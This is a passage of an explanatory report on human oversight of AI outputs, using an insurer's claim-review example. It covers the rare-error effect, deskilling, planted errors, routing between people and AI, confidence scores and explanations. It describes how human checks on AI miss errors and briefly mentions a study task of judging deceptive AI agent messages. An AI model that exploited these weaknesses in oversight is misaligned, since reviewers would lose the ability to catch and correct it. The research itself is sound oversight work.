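| 2% | Equal | 17% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 20 times | 71% | 7% |

Her ability is the same in every row. In the second row, 1,000 drafts contain 20 errors. She catches three or four of them and wrongly flags one or two correct drafts. Counting both missed errors and wrong flags, she makes about 18 mistakes, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed the drafts. With the threshold that suited the first row, she would have caught about 17 errors but flagged about 156 correct drafts, for a total of about 159 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake count equally, she can do no better than to miss most of the errors.

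In the third row she catches 14 errors and wrongly flags about 72 correct drafts. With her review there are many more mistakes than the system made by itself, but less than half the harm, because a missed error does as much harm as 20 false alarms. An insurer can also make false alarms less harmful by having a flag lead to a second look rather than an immediate change. A false alarm then takes a few minutes and spoils nothing, so the assessor can flag more drafts.

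Telling assessors that misses matter more may not be enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

Real searchers seem to adjust to rare targets less than they would need to in order to minimise total mistakes. Someone who missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence, and raised false alarms equally often, would have a sensitivity of about 2.95. To minimise total mistakes at 1% prevalence, she would have to miss about 53% of targets. The people in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment missed 30%. Perhaps they cared more about misses than about false alarms, or adapted only partly to how rare the targets were. A higher miss rate does not prove carelessness. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe think the response to rarity is probably adaptive in most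 circumstances, though perhaps not in medical screening.

The formula assumes that the assessor knows the true error rate. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people come to rely on a system more with each satisfactory use, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. They offer no data, but the model shows how this could happen. The true error rate is 20 in 1,000, but the assessor in the second row flags only about 5 drafts in 1,000. If she took her flag rate as the system's error rate and set her threshold to match, she would catch only 5% of the errors. She would then flag even fewer drafts and might conclude that the system had improved.

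Evidence on feedback suggests this spiral is not inevitable. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People who learned after each image whether they had been right became more reluctant to report rare targets than people who got no feedback. Nearly all the feedback confirmed that no target was present. Caruso and colleagues suggest that without feedback, people who keep answering "nothing there" may begin to doubt their ability to spot a target.

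Another reason to give assessors feedback on double-cover claims rather than random ones is that a long run of results confirming that the draft was right might make them less willing to flag anything.

### Early stopping and wandering attention

Across the same 62 comparisons, rarity raised people's criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations and did not reliably change their sensitivity, as the formula predicts. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results.

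But the model assumes that the assessor has read the file and formed a suspicion. If she approves the draft before reaching the second insurer's policy, no threshold will help her catch the error. In visual search, people often answer "nothing there" sooner when targets are rare, which suggests that they stop before they have looked at everything. Researchers calculate the criterion from hits and false alarms, and early stopping can lower both, so it may account for part of the measured shift. The importance of early stopping is disputed. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it as the reason people miss rare targets in moving displays.

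People also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A stricter criterion would not explain those misses. Motor habit may also contribute. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some searchers get so used to answering "absent" that they respond before they have properly seen the target. Assessors who click "approve" hundreds of times a day could easily do the same.

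Fatigue and boredom can't fully explain the misses either. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* kept the total number of targets constant and changed only how common each kind was. People still missed more of whichever kind was rarer.

These causes call for different remedies. An assessor who reads every page but gives the system the benefit of the doubt needs a lower threshold for flagging errors, and might adopt one if false alarms had milder consequences. An assessor who stops reading early needs shorter files or the decisive page placed first. If an assessor's mind wanders, a change of task is more likely to help than another reminder.

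### Losing the skill that checking needs

Sensitivity matters when errors are rare. If the assessor's sensitivity fell from 2 to 1.5, her catch rate in the second row of the table would fall from 17% to 3%. Even with misses counted 20 times, it would fall from 71% to 56%. Bainbridge expected automation to cause such a decline, because people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results. She noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. The most successful systems, where people rarely need to step in, might therefore require the most investment in training.

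The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where, from the end of 2021, AI marked possible growths on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

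Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged over 27 years of experience.

The study was observational, and every centre introduced the AI, so there was no comparison group of doctors who continued without it. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men. Adjusting for age and sex did not shrink the difference, but it could not account for other changes over those months. Advanced adenomas are the more dangerous kind, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

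Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised for decades. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less thoroughly because they had got used to waiting for the AI's marks. In a letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when they had AI help. If inattention is the cause, a reminder that the AI is off might restore much of the lost performance, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover.

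van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, which does harm only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. An editorial on later work by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, takes that work as a reassuring sign that doctors who use such tools learn from them.

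The colonoscopy evidence is a reason to measure unaided skill, but it is too weak to show that AI destroys that skill. New assessors may be the greater worry for the insurer, because someone who has only reviewed drafts may never have worked out for herself which of two policies pays first.

### Planted errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an obvious remedy is to plant more. Many countries require this in airports. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a fake image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns that it was a test once she reports it. Authorities use the system mainly to train screeners and monitor their individual performance (a later section covers using planted errors to measure catch rates).

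Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real Ts that students found, and false alarms stayed very rare.

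Planting targets showed a serious limit in the second experiment, where students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were one letter, students found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, but did not inspect more items before giving up. This may explain why they found more of only one letter.

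An insurer that planted double-cover errors could therefore expect assessors to find more double-cover errors, but should not expect them to find kinds of error it had not planted. Planted errors have to cover the whole error profile, and they offer little protection against weaknesses missing from the profile. They also have to look like the system's own mistakes, because assessors shown a draft with an absurdly large payment would mainly learn to look for absurdly large payments.

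Other evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms. Making people respond more slowly did not work, so a delay before the "approve" button becomes active may achieve little. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read every image.

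Signal detection theory predicts the extra false alarms. Suppose the insurer mixes 89 planted errors into every 1,000 real drafts, raising the share of wrong drafts the assessor sees from 2% to about 10%. If she adjusts her threshold accordingly, her catch rate on real errors rises from 17% to 46%, and her false alarm rate from 0.2% to 1.8%. In 1,000 real drafts, she catches about six more errors but also flags 16 more correct drafts. Even before counting the time she spends on the planted drafts, this is worth doing only if a missed error is nearly three times as harmful as a false alarm. Becker and colleagues' students caught more targets without extra false alarms, but they were looking for only one or two known shapes.

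Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which an aid made performance worse because the operator still made every decision himself and checking the computer was extra work. Telling assessors immediately that an error was planted reduces the danger of distrust, since they need not blame the system for it. False feedback, which tells searchers they have missed targets that were never there, can reduce the low-prevalence effect, but an insurer that used it would mislead its assessors about both the system and themselves.

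### Concentrating the errors and handing back the work

Another way to raise the proportion of errors among the drafts an assessor sees is to remove drafts that are almost certainly right. In the original claims example, 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors, 30 of them among the 100 double-cover claims. An assessor with a sensitivity of 2 who treats all the drafts alike and minimises total mistakes catches 16 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags six correct drafts. If she sees only the 100 double-cover drafts, she catches more errors, 21 or 22 of the 30, and wrongly flags five correct drafts.

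Nobody then looks at the other 900 drafts, which contain 20 errors. Even so, about 34 final decisions are wrong, compared with about 40 when she reviews everything. An assessor who already knows that double-cover claims are risky could lower her threshold for them without a separate pile, and would get even fewer decisions wrong. Separating the claims helps assessors who would otherwise use one threshold for all of them.

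Rotation helps maintain attention and skill by regularly having people do the work themselves. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) handed an automated task back to the operator for a short time and then automated it again. Operators monitored the automation better afterwards, whether the handover followed a fixed plan or depended on how well they were doing. Bainbridge had similarly proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical.

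The insurer could use rotation by having each assessor decide a few claims every day without seeing a draft. Some should be claims that the system handles well, because assessors will otherwise stop using the skills those claims require. The decisions would also provide the separate record of unaided performance that van de Sande and colleagues recommend, so the insurer could see a decline before it had to rely on an assessor's judgment alone. The number of claims needed is unknown and may differ between an assessor with twenty years' experience and one who started after the system arrived.

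## Decide which cases people judge and which the AI judges

The central tension in overseeing an AI whose errors are unlike a person's is that this difference makes the errors hard to predict but also makes a second judge worth having. An assessor who made mistakes on the same claims as the system could easily foresee its errors but could not correct them. An assessor who made mistakes on quite different claims could correct nearly all of the system's errors, if someone knew which claims to give her.

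In the earlier example of error consistency, the system gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and an assessor working alone gets 100 wrong, including 20 that the system also gets wrong. Someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would get only those 20 wrong. If the assessor's errors included all 50 of the system's errors, combining their answers could not correct any of those 50.

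### Opportunity, risk and a perfect router

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give these quantities names. *Opportunity* is the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. *Risk* is the share where the AI is right and the person is wrong. A router is a rule that decides whose answer to use in each case, and it improves on the AI only if it collects more of the opportunity than of the risk. A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever there is one, has an accuracy of

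*AI accuracy + opportunity*

The most that any router could gain over the better of the two judges is the smaller of opportunity and risk. In the claims example, the opportunity is 3% and the risk is 8%, so a router could gain at most 3 percentage points.

Shi and colleagues measured these quantities on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Most of the tasks resemble overseeing an AI, such as judging whether an AI agent's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common answer among the three counted as the human answer.

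Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Their answers overlapped as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect router would therefore have been right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% of items. With a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, the opportunity was 13.2%, and a perfect router would have been right on 76.6% of items.

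People and Sonnet made different errors, but their errors overlapped considerably. People were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. If the errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of those items, and a perfect router would have reached 87% accuracy. The two models' errors overlapped even more. On the items held back for testing, a perfect router choosing between the two models would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78–79% for either model paired with people. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate overall than Gemini. An insurer choosing a second judge should therefore consider how many of the first judge's errors each candidate corrects, as well as its overall accuracy.

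Ordinary work probably offers less opportunity than this. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial model was right less than 70% of the time, because combining judges gains little when one of them is nearly perfect. In an earlier study of 1,886 items, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found an opportunity of 8.9%. But the raters in both studies were not specialists, and an experienced assessor might correct more.

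### AI help can remove the useful disagreements

Shi and colleagues gave some raters help from an AI before they answered. In one version, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Kind of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
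|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the raters with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With candidate answers, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, which lowered the perfect router's accuracy from 78.0% to 72.4%. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would miss this loss.

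In one set of deception questions, Sonnet's preferred candidate was sometimes wrong even though the right one was also on the screen. Raters who chose a listed candidate in those cases picked the right one only 11% of the time. Raters often had little to do on the smaller questions. For questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller ones.

Shi and colleagues ran each condition in this comparison as a separate online study and did not randomise people across conditions, so the people with help may have differed from those without it. The AI helper also could not search the web, while the comparison models could on two datasets. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from poor help on factual questions.

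Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern when they showed people a model's two most likely answers. On items where the model was unsure, this raised people's accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The help did not reduce how often people corrected the model, but most of the benefit came from people adopting answers the model already had. An organisation that wants independent human judgement has reason to collect some of it without AI help.

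### Combinations depend on who is better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

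One of the pooled studies shows both results. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This idea is plausible but untested. It matters because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. If the AI judges better than the person, having the person make the final decision on every case makes poor use of the differences between them.

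Only three of the 106 experiments instead divided the work between people and AI in advance. The average result of those three was positive but could easily be due to chance. In their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

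### Let the AI decide when it is confident

A simple way to divide cases is to let the AI decide alone when its confidence is above a threshold and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out where the threshold should be and then tested it. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o supplied a probability *x* that each statement was true, which the researchers adjusted to match how often statements with similar probabilities were true.

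An AI that acts on *x* is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V(x)* be how often people are right when they have seen *x*. The AI should decide alone wherever

*max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)*

Agarwal and colleagues call *V* a "sufficient statistic" because the designer can use it to choose a policy without knowing why people respond as they do. This requires *V* to depend only on the probability people see, not on how the designer chose which cases to show them. The estimate of *V* comes from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements. When *x* was 50%, the AI could do no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. People did better than the AI when *x* was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range.

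They then tried several policies on new participants:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The last two results are too close to tell apart. Nearly all the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, and showing people the AI's probabilities for their share added almost nothing.

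These participants gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own findings. The physicians and radiologists described earlier often gave wrong advice too much weight. Letting the AI decide alone when it is confident avoids both mistakes, but then nobody will catch its confident errors.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but its advantage over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. On most of the statements left to people, they would do only slightly better than Sol. Even the 0.4-point advantage is uncertain, because the researchers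 checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 were on statements with wrong or ambiguous labels.

### What a confidence score has to do

A confidence threshold works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Calibration does not guarantee this, since a claims system that got 95% of its drafts right and reported 95% confidence in every one would be perfectly calibrated.

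Discrimination is the property that matters. Researchers often measure it by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Shi and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence and found an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

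If the claims system's confidence score had an AUROC of 0.73, and the scores of right and wrong drafts followed bell curves of equal width, the 100 least confident drafts out of 1,000 would contain about 16 of the 50 errors. A random 100 would contain about five, but the 100 double-cover claims contain 30. The score would need an AUROC of about 0.89 to find as many errors as selecting the claims with a second insurer.

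Scores of this quality helped little when Shi and colleagues used them to route cases between people and a model. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, adjustment and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single judge. Some combinations did gain accuracy. Across all the held-out items, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

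Xu and colleagues' best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but their study was far too small to establish a gain of that size. On their deception tasks, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This method gives high confidence to errors that the model makes consistently. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the router ignored 39 correct human answers.

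A score can also look better across a mix of tasks than it is on any one of them. After Shi and colleagues adjusted the models' scores, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4–9 points across all tasks combined, but 14–18 points within a single dataset. The insurer should therefore measure calibration and discrimination separately for each kind of claim.

Features of the case or the answer may identify errors better than confidence does. In one dataset, people and models marked each of several answers to a cultural question as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true and people disagreed with it, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. In disagreements where Sonnet marked exactly one answer true, people were right 20 times and Sonnet 133 times. A router could use this pattern without knowing the right answer. But Shi and colleagues noticed it after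 seeing the results, and it depends on most questions in the dataset having only one true answer.

Such rules may not transfer to other work. Shi and colleagues gave a language model a written list of the kinds of question on which people had beaten the AI in Xu and colleagues' study, and asked it to route new questions. On average, this routing did no better than the AI alone. The insurer needs rules based on the errors its own system makes, and it should test those rules on claims it did not use to find them.

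### Abstention

An AI system can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong and ask the person to decide. Designers often evaluate this in simulations, which assume people then decide as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians.

The clinicians read cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes. Each cause has its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them. Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with an AI that gave a separate prediction for each cause. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every prediction or only the correct ones, with a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

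When the AI was wrong about a condition, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions partly restored accuracy, but clinicians then left more of the patients who needed treatment untreated than they had when working alone. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice.

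They may have assumed the condition was absent because the AI didn't mention it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that an omission didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

The experiment tested abstention under favorable conditions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real system would have to rely on a confidence score and would let some wrong predictions through.

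The danger is greatest for the insurer where the system flags problems, because if it gives no opinion on whether an invoice is forged, an assessor may conclude that nothing looked suspicious. The insurer could send her the claim as ordinary work, without a draft or message. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so the insurer would have to compare her errors on these claims with her errors on claims the system had never handled.

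### Learned deferral

An abstention rule is based only on whether the AI is likely to be wrong, but a person may be just as likely to be wrong on the same case. Xu and colleagues examined 122 items on which their model was least confident. The model was right on 37.7% of them and people on 35.2%, so giving all of them to people would not have improved accuracy. Perfect routing, which gives each item to whichever of the two would get it right, would have reached 53.3%.

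Learned deferral estimates both judges' chances of error. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model to make decisions and, together with it, a second function that chooses which cases to pass on. Let *a* be the AI's chance of error on a case and *p* the person's. Let *c* be the cost of the person's time, measured in errors, and let *r* be 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it does not. The aim is to minimise the average over all cases of

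*(1 − r)·a + r·(p + c)*

The best rule is to hand a case to a person when *a − p > c*, meaning that the AI's error *a* exceeds the person's error *p* by enough to justify her time, *c*. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) shows that the same rule applies when deferral is added to an existing AI, as it would be for an insurer that buys its system. Without *p*, the rule becomes ordinary abstention, in which the AI hands over cases based only on its own error.

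Suppose assessors get 5 of the 100 double-cover claims wrong and 95 of the other 900, while the system gets 30 of the double-cover claims wrong and 20 of the others. Assessors' error rate is 25 points lower on double-cover claims and about 8 points higher on the rest, so the rule gives them the double-cover claims unless their time is very costly. Dividing the claims simply by kind achieves complementarity, because the two together make 5 + 20 = 25 errors, compared with 50 for the system alone and 100 for the assessors alone.

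*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) extends the method to several people. Its deferral function assigns each case to the AI or a particular person, within limits on how many cases each person can take. An insurer could use this to send double-cover claims to the assessors who handle them best without overloading them.

The method needs records, possibly many, of what people decided on the same cases without AI help, along with the right answers. Shi and colleagues trained a similar router on 794 questions, using a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The router sent 95.8% of the more than 3,000 test questions to people, and routing produced only 13 more correct answers than people alone. It did not consistently beat the better judge on each dataset.

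Dividing the cases between people and the AI can also make the estimates out of date. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most deferral methods ignore how people's beliefs and effort change with the cases they receive. An assessor who knows she gets only the claims that are hard for the system may check them more carefully or tire of them. The insurer should re-estimate her error rate after the new arrangement has run for a while.

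### Separate judgements and second readings

The insurer could instead have a person and the AI judge every case separately and then combine their answers, without having to predict where either will fail. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that tested this approach on over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. Groups with several people and several models were the most accurate.

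A majority vote needs at least three judges. If an assessor and the system disagree about whether to pay a claim, and the insurer always sides with the one that is more accurate overall, its decisions are only as accurate as that judge's. To do better, it needs a third judge or a confidence score that shows which judge is more likely to be right on each claim. If the system is right 95% of the time, two assessors are each right 90% of the time and all their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 98.1% of the time, which means 19 errors in 1,000 claims instead of the system's 50. Real errors overlap, so the gain would be smaller, and two people would have to judge every claim.

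Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that carefully combining people's judgements with the AI's may be only slightly more accurate than dividing the cases well between them. They calculated that the best possible combination of each participant's stated probability with the AI's was right on 75.3% of statements, compared with 74.9% when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest. However, participants had seen the AI's probability before giving their own, so the two judgements were not fully independent.

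In second reading, an assessor decides each claim without seeing the system's draft, and a specialist settles the claims on which the two disagree. In the example at the start of this section, the assessor and the system would disagree on 110 of the 1,000 claims. If the specialist got 95% of those right, about 5 or 6 errors would remain among them. The assessor and the system would both be wrong on another 20 claims, and those errors would go unnoticed if the two gave the same wrong answer. Replacing the assessor with a second AI system would be cheaper, but the greater overlap between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors suggests that more shared mistakes would get through.

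Second reading leaves about 26 errors, almost the same as the 25 that remained when assessors judged only the double-cover claims. But it takes 1,000 decisions by assessors and 110 by specialists, while having assessors judge only the double-cover claims takes 100 decisions. An insurer that knows which kinds of claims its system gets wrong can avoid most of that work. One that has just bought or updated a system may need second readings for a while to find out.

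## Choose what to show beside the output

However the insurer divides its claims, an assessor will still review some drafts, and someone has to decide what else she sees. Her screen could show how confident the system is, its explanation, the policy passages it based its decision on, or an argument for a different decision.

All of these should help her accept right drafts and correct wrong ones, but anything that makes a right draft more convincing tends to do the same for a wrong one. In Shi and colleagues' study, for instance, raters who saw a model's candidate answers with short reasons corrected fewer of its errors.

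### Confidence

A confidence score should tell the assessor how carefully to check a draft. To do that, it has to be calibrated, so that 80% means 80% right, and it also has to discriminate between right and wrong drafts. Here are three scores the claims system might display, of which the second matches its true accuracy on each kind of draft:

| Score | On double-cover drafts | On other drafts | Calibrated? | AUROC |
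|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 95% | 95% | Yes | 0.50 |
| By kind | 70% | 98% | Yes | 0.76 |
| Inflated | 99% | 99.9% | No | 0.76 |

The flat score is calibrated, but it gives the assessor no reason to check one draft rather than another. The inflated score ranks the drafts exactly as the by-kind score does, so a computer could use it to route claims. But an assessor who reads "99%" beside a double-cover draft will probably approve it.

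The insurer can correct the inflated score by replacing each value with the measured accuracy of the drafts that received it, so 99% becomes 70% and 99.9% becomes 98%. This doesn't improve the flat score unless the insurer measures accuracy separately for each kind of claim, which would turn the flat score into the by-kind score. An error profile can therefore provide discrimination that the system's own score lacks.

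Many AI systems display no confidence score, so people have to judge from the wording whether an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people miss without the score. The researchers calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They then showed people the question and the model's written explanation, but not the confidence score, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

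The three models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates were only slightly better than guessing, with AUROCs of about 0.6. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time, which made overestimates easier.

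In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in answers that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long justification beside a draft could therefore make an assessor more confident without helping her judge whether the draft is right.

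Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence should help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to match, and people's estimates were then better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and across the multiple-choice experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A reviewer who sees a low score can suspect that something may be wrong, but she still needs a way to find the right answer, as an assessor has when the policy is in front of her.

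### When the score is wrong

Displaying a model's confidence does harm when that confidence is badly calibrated, and few users notice the miscalibration. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which four language models and human participants both tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as trivia questions.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on 126 people who had to identify the city in a photograph. Participants chose one of three cities, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

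| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's displayed confidence was off by an average of ten points in either direction, participants lost about two fifths of the benefit of having the AI. They followed too much wrong advice when it was overconfident and rejected too much correct advice when it was underconfident. Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI and 29% with the underconfident one recognised that its confidence was inaccurate.

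In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave feedback after each practice photograph and reported the AI's overall performance. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. Those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their results were no better overall.

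Someone who knows that a score is ten points too high on average can adjust for it, but these participants seem to have trusted the AI less altogether, even though its predictions were as accurate as before. The insurer should therefore correct a bad score before displaying it, rather than add a warning, and repeat the correction whenever the vendor updates the system.

### Explanations that persuade

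An explanation should let the assessor see whether the reasoning behind a draft makes sense. By 2020, many studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these studies the AI alone would have done better than people using it. In one study, people alone spotted deceptive reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation.

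Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI or, for the LSAT questions, a written argument.

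People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve their results. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The beer reviews suggest how this can happen. If a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, but only the praise is highlighted, a reader may stop there and agree that the review is positive. An assessor could make the same mistake if the system highlighted the first insurer's promise to pay but not the second insurer's policy. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study, highlighting words for the opposite answer as well misled people less, but they performed worse overall than with one-sided highlighting.

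### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that explanations don't necessarily have this effect. In their view, people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people will do neither and just accept the answer.

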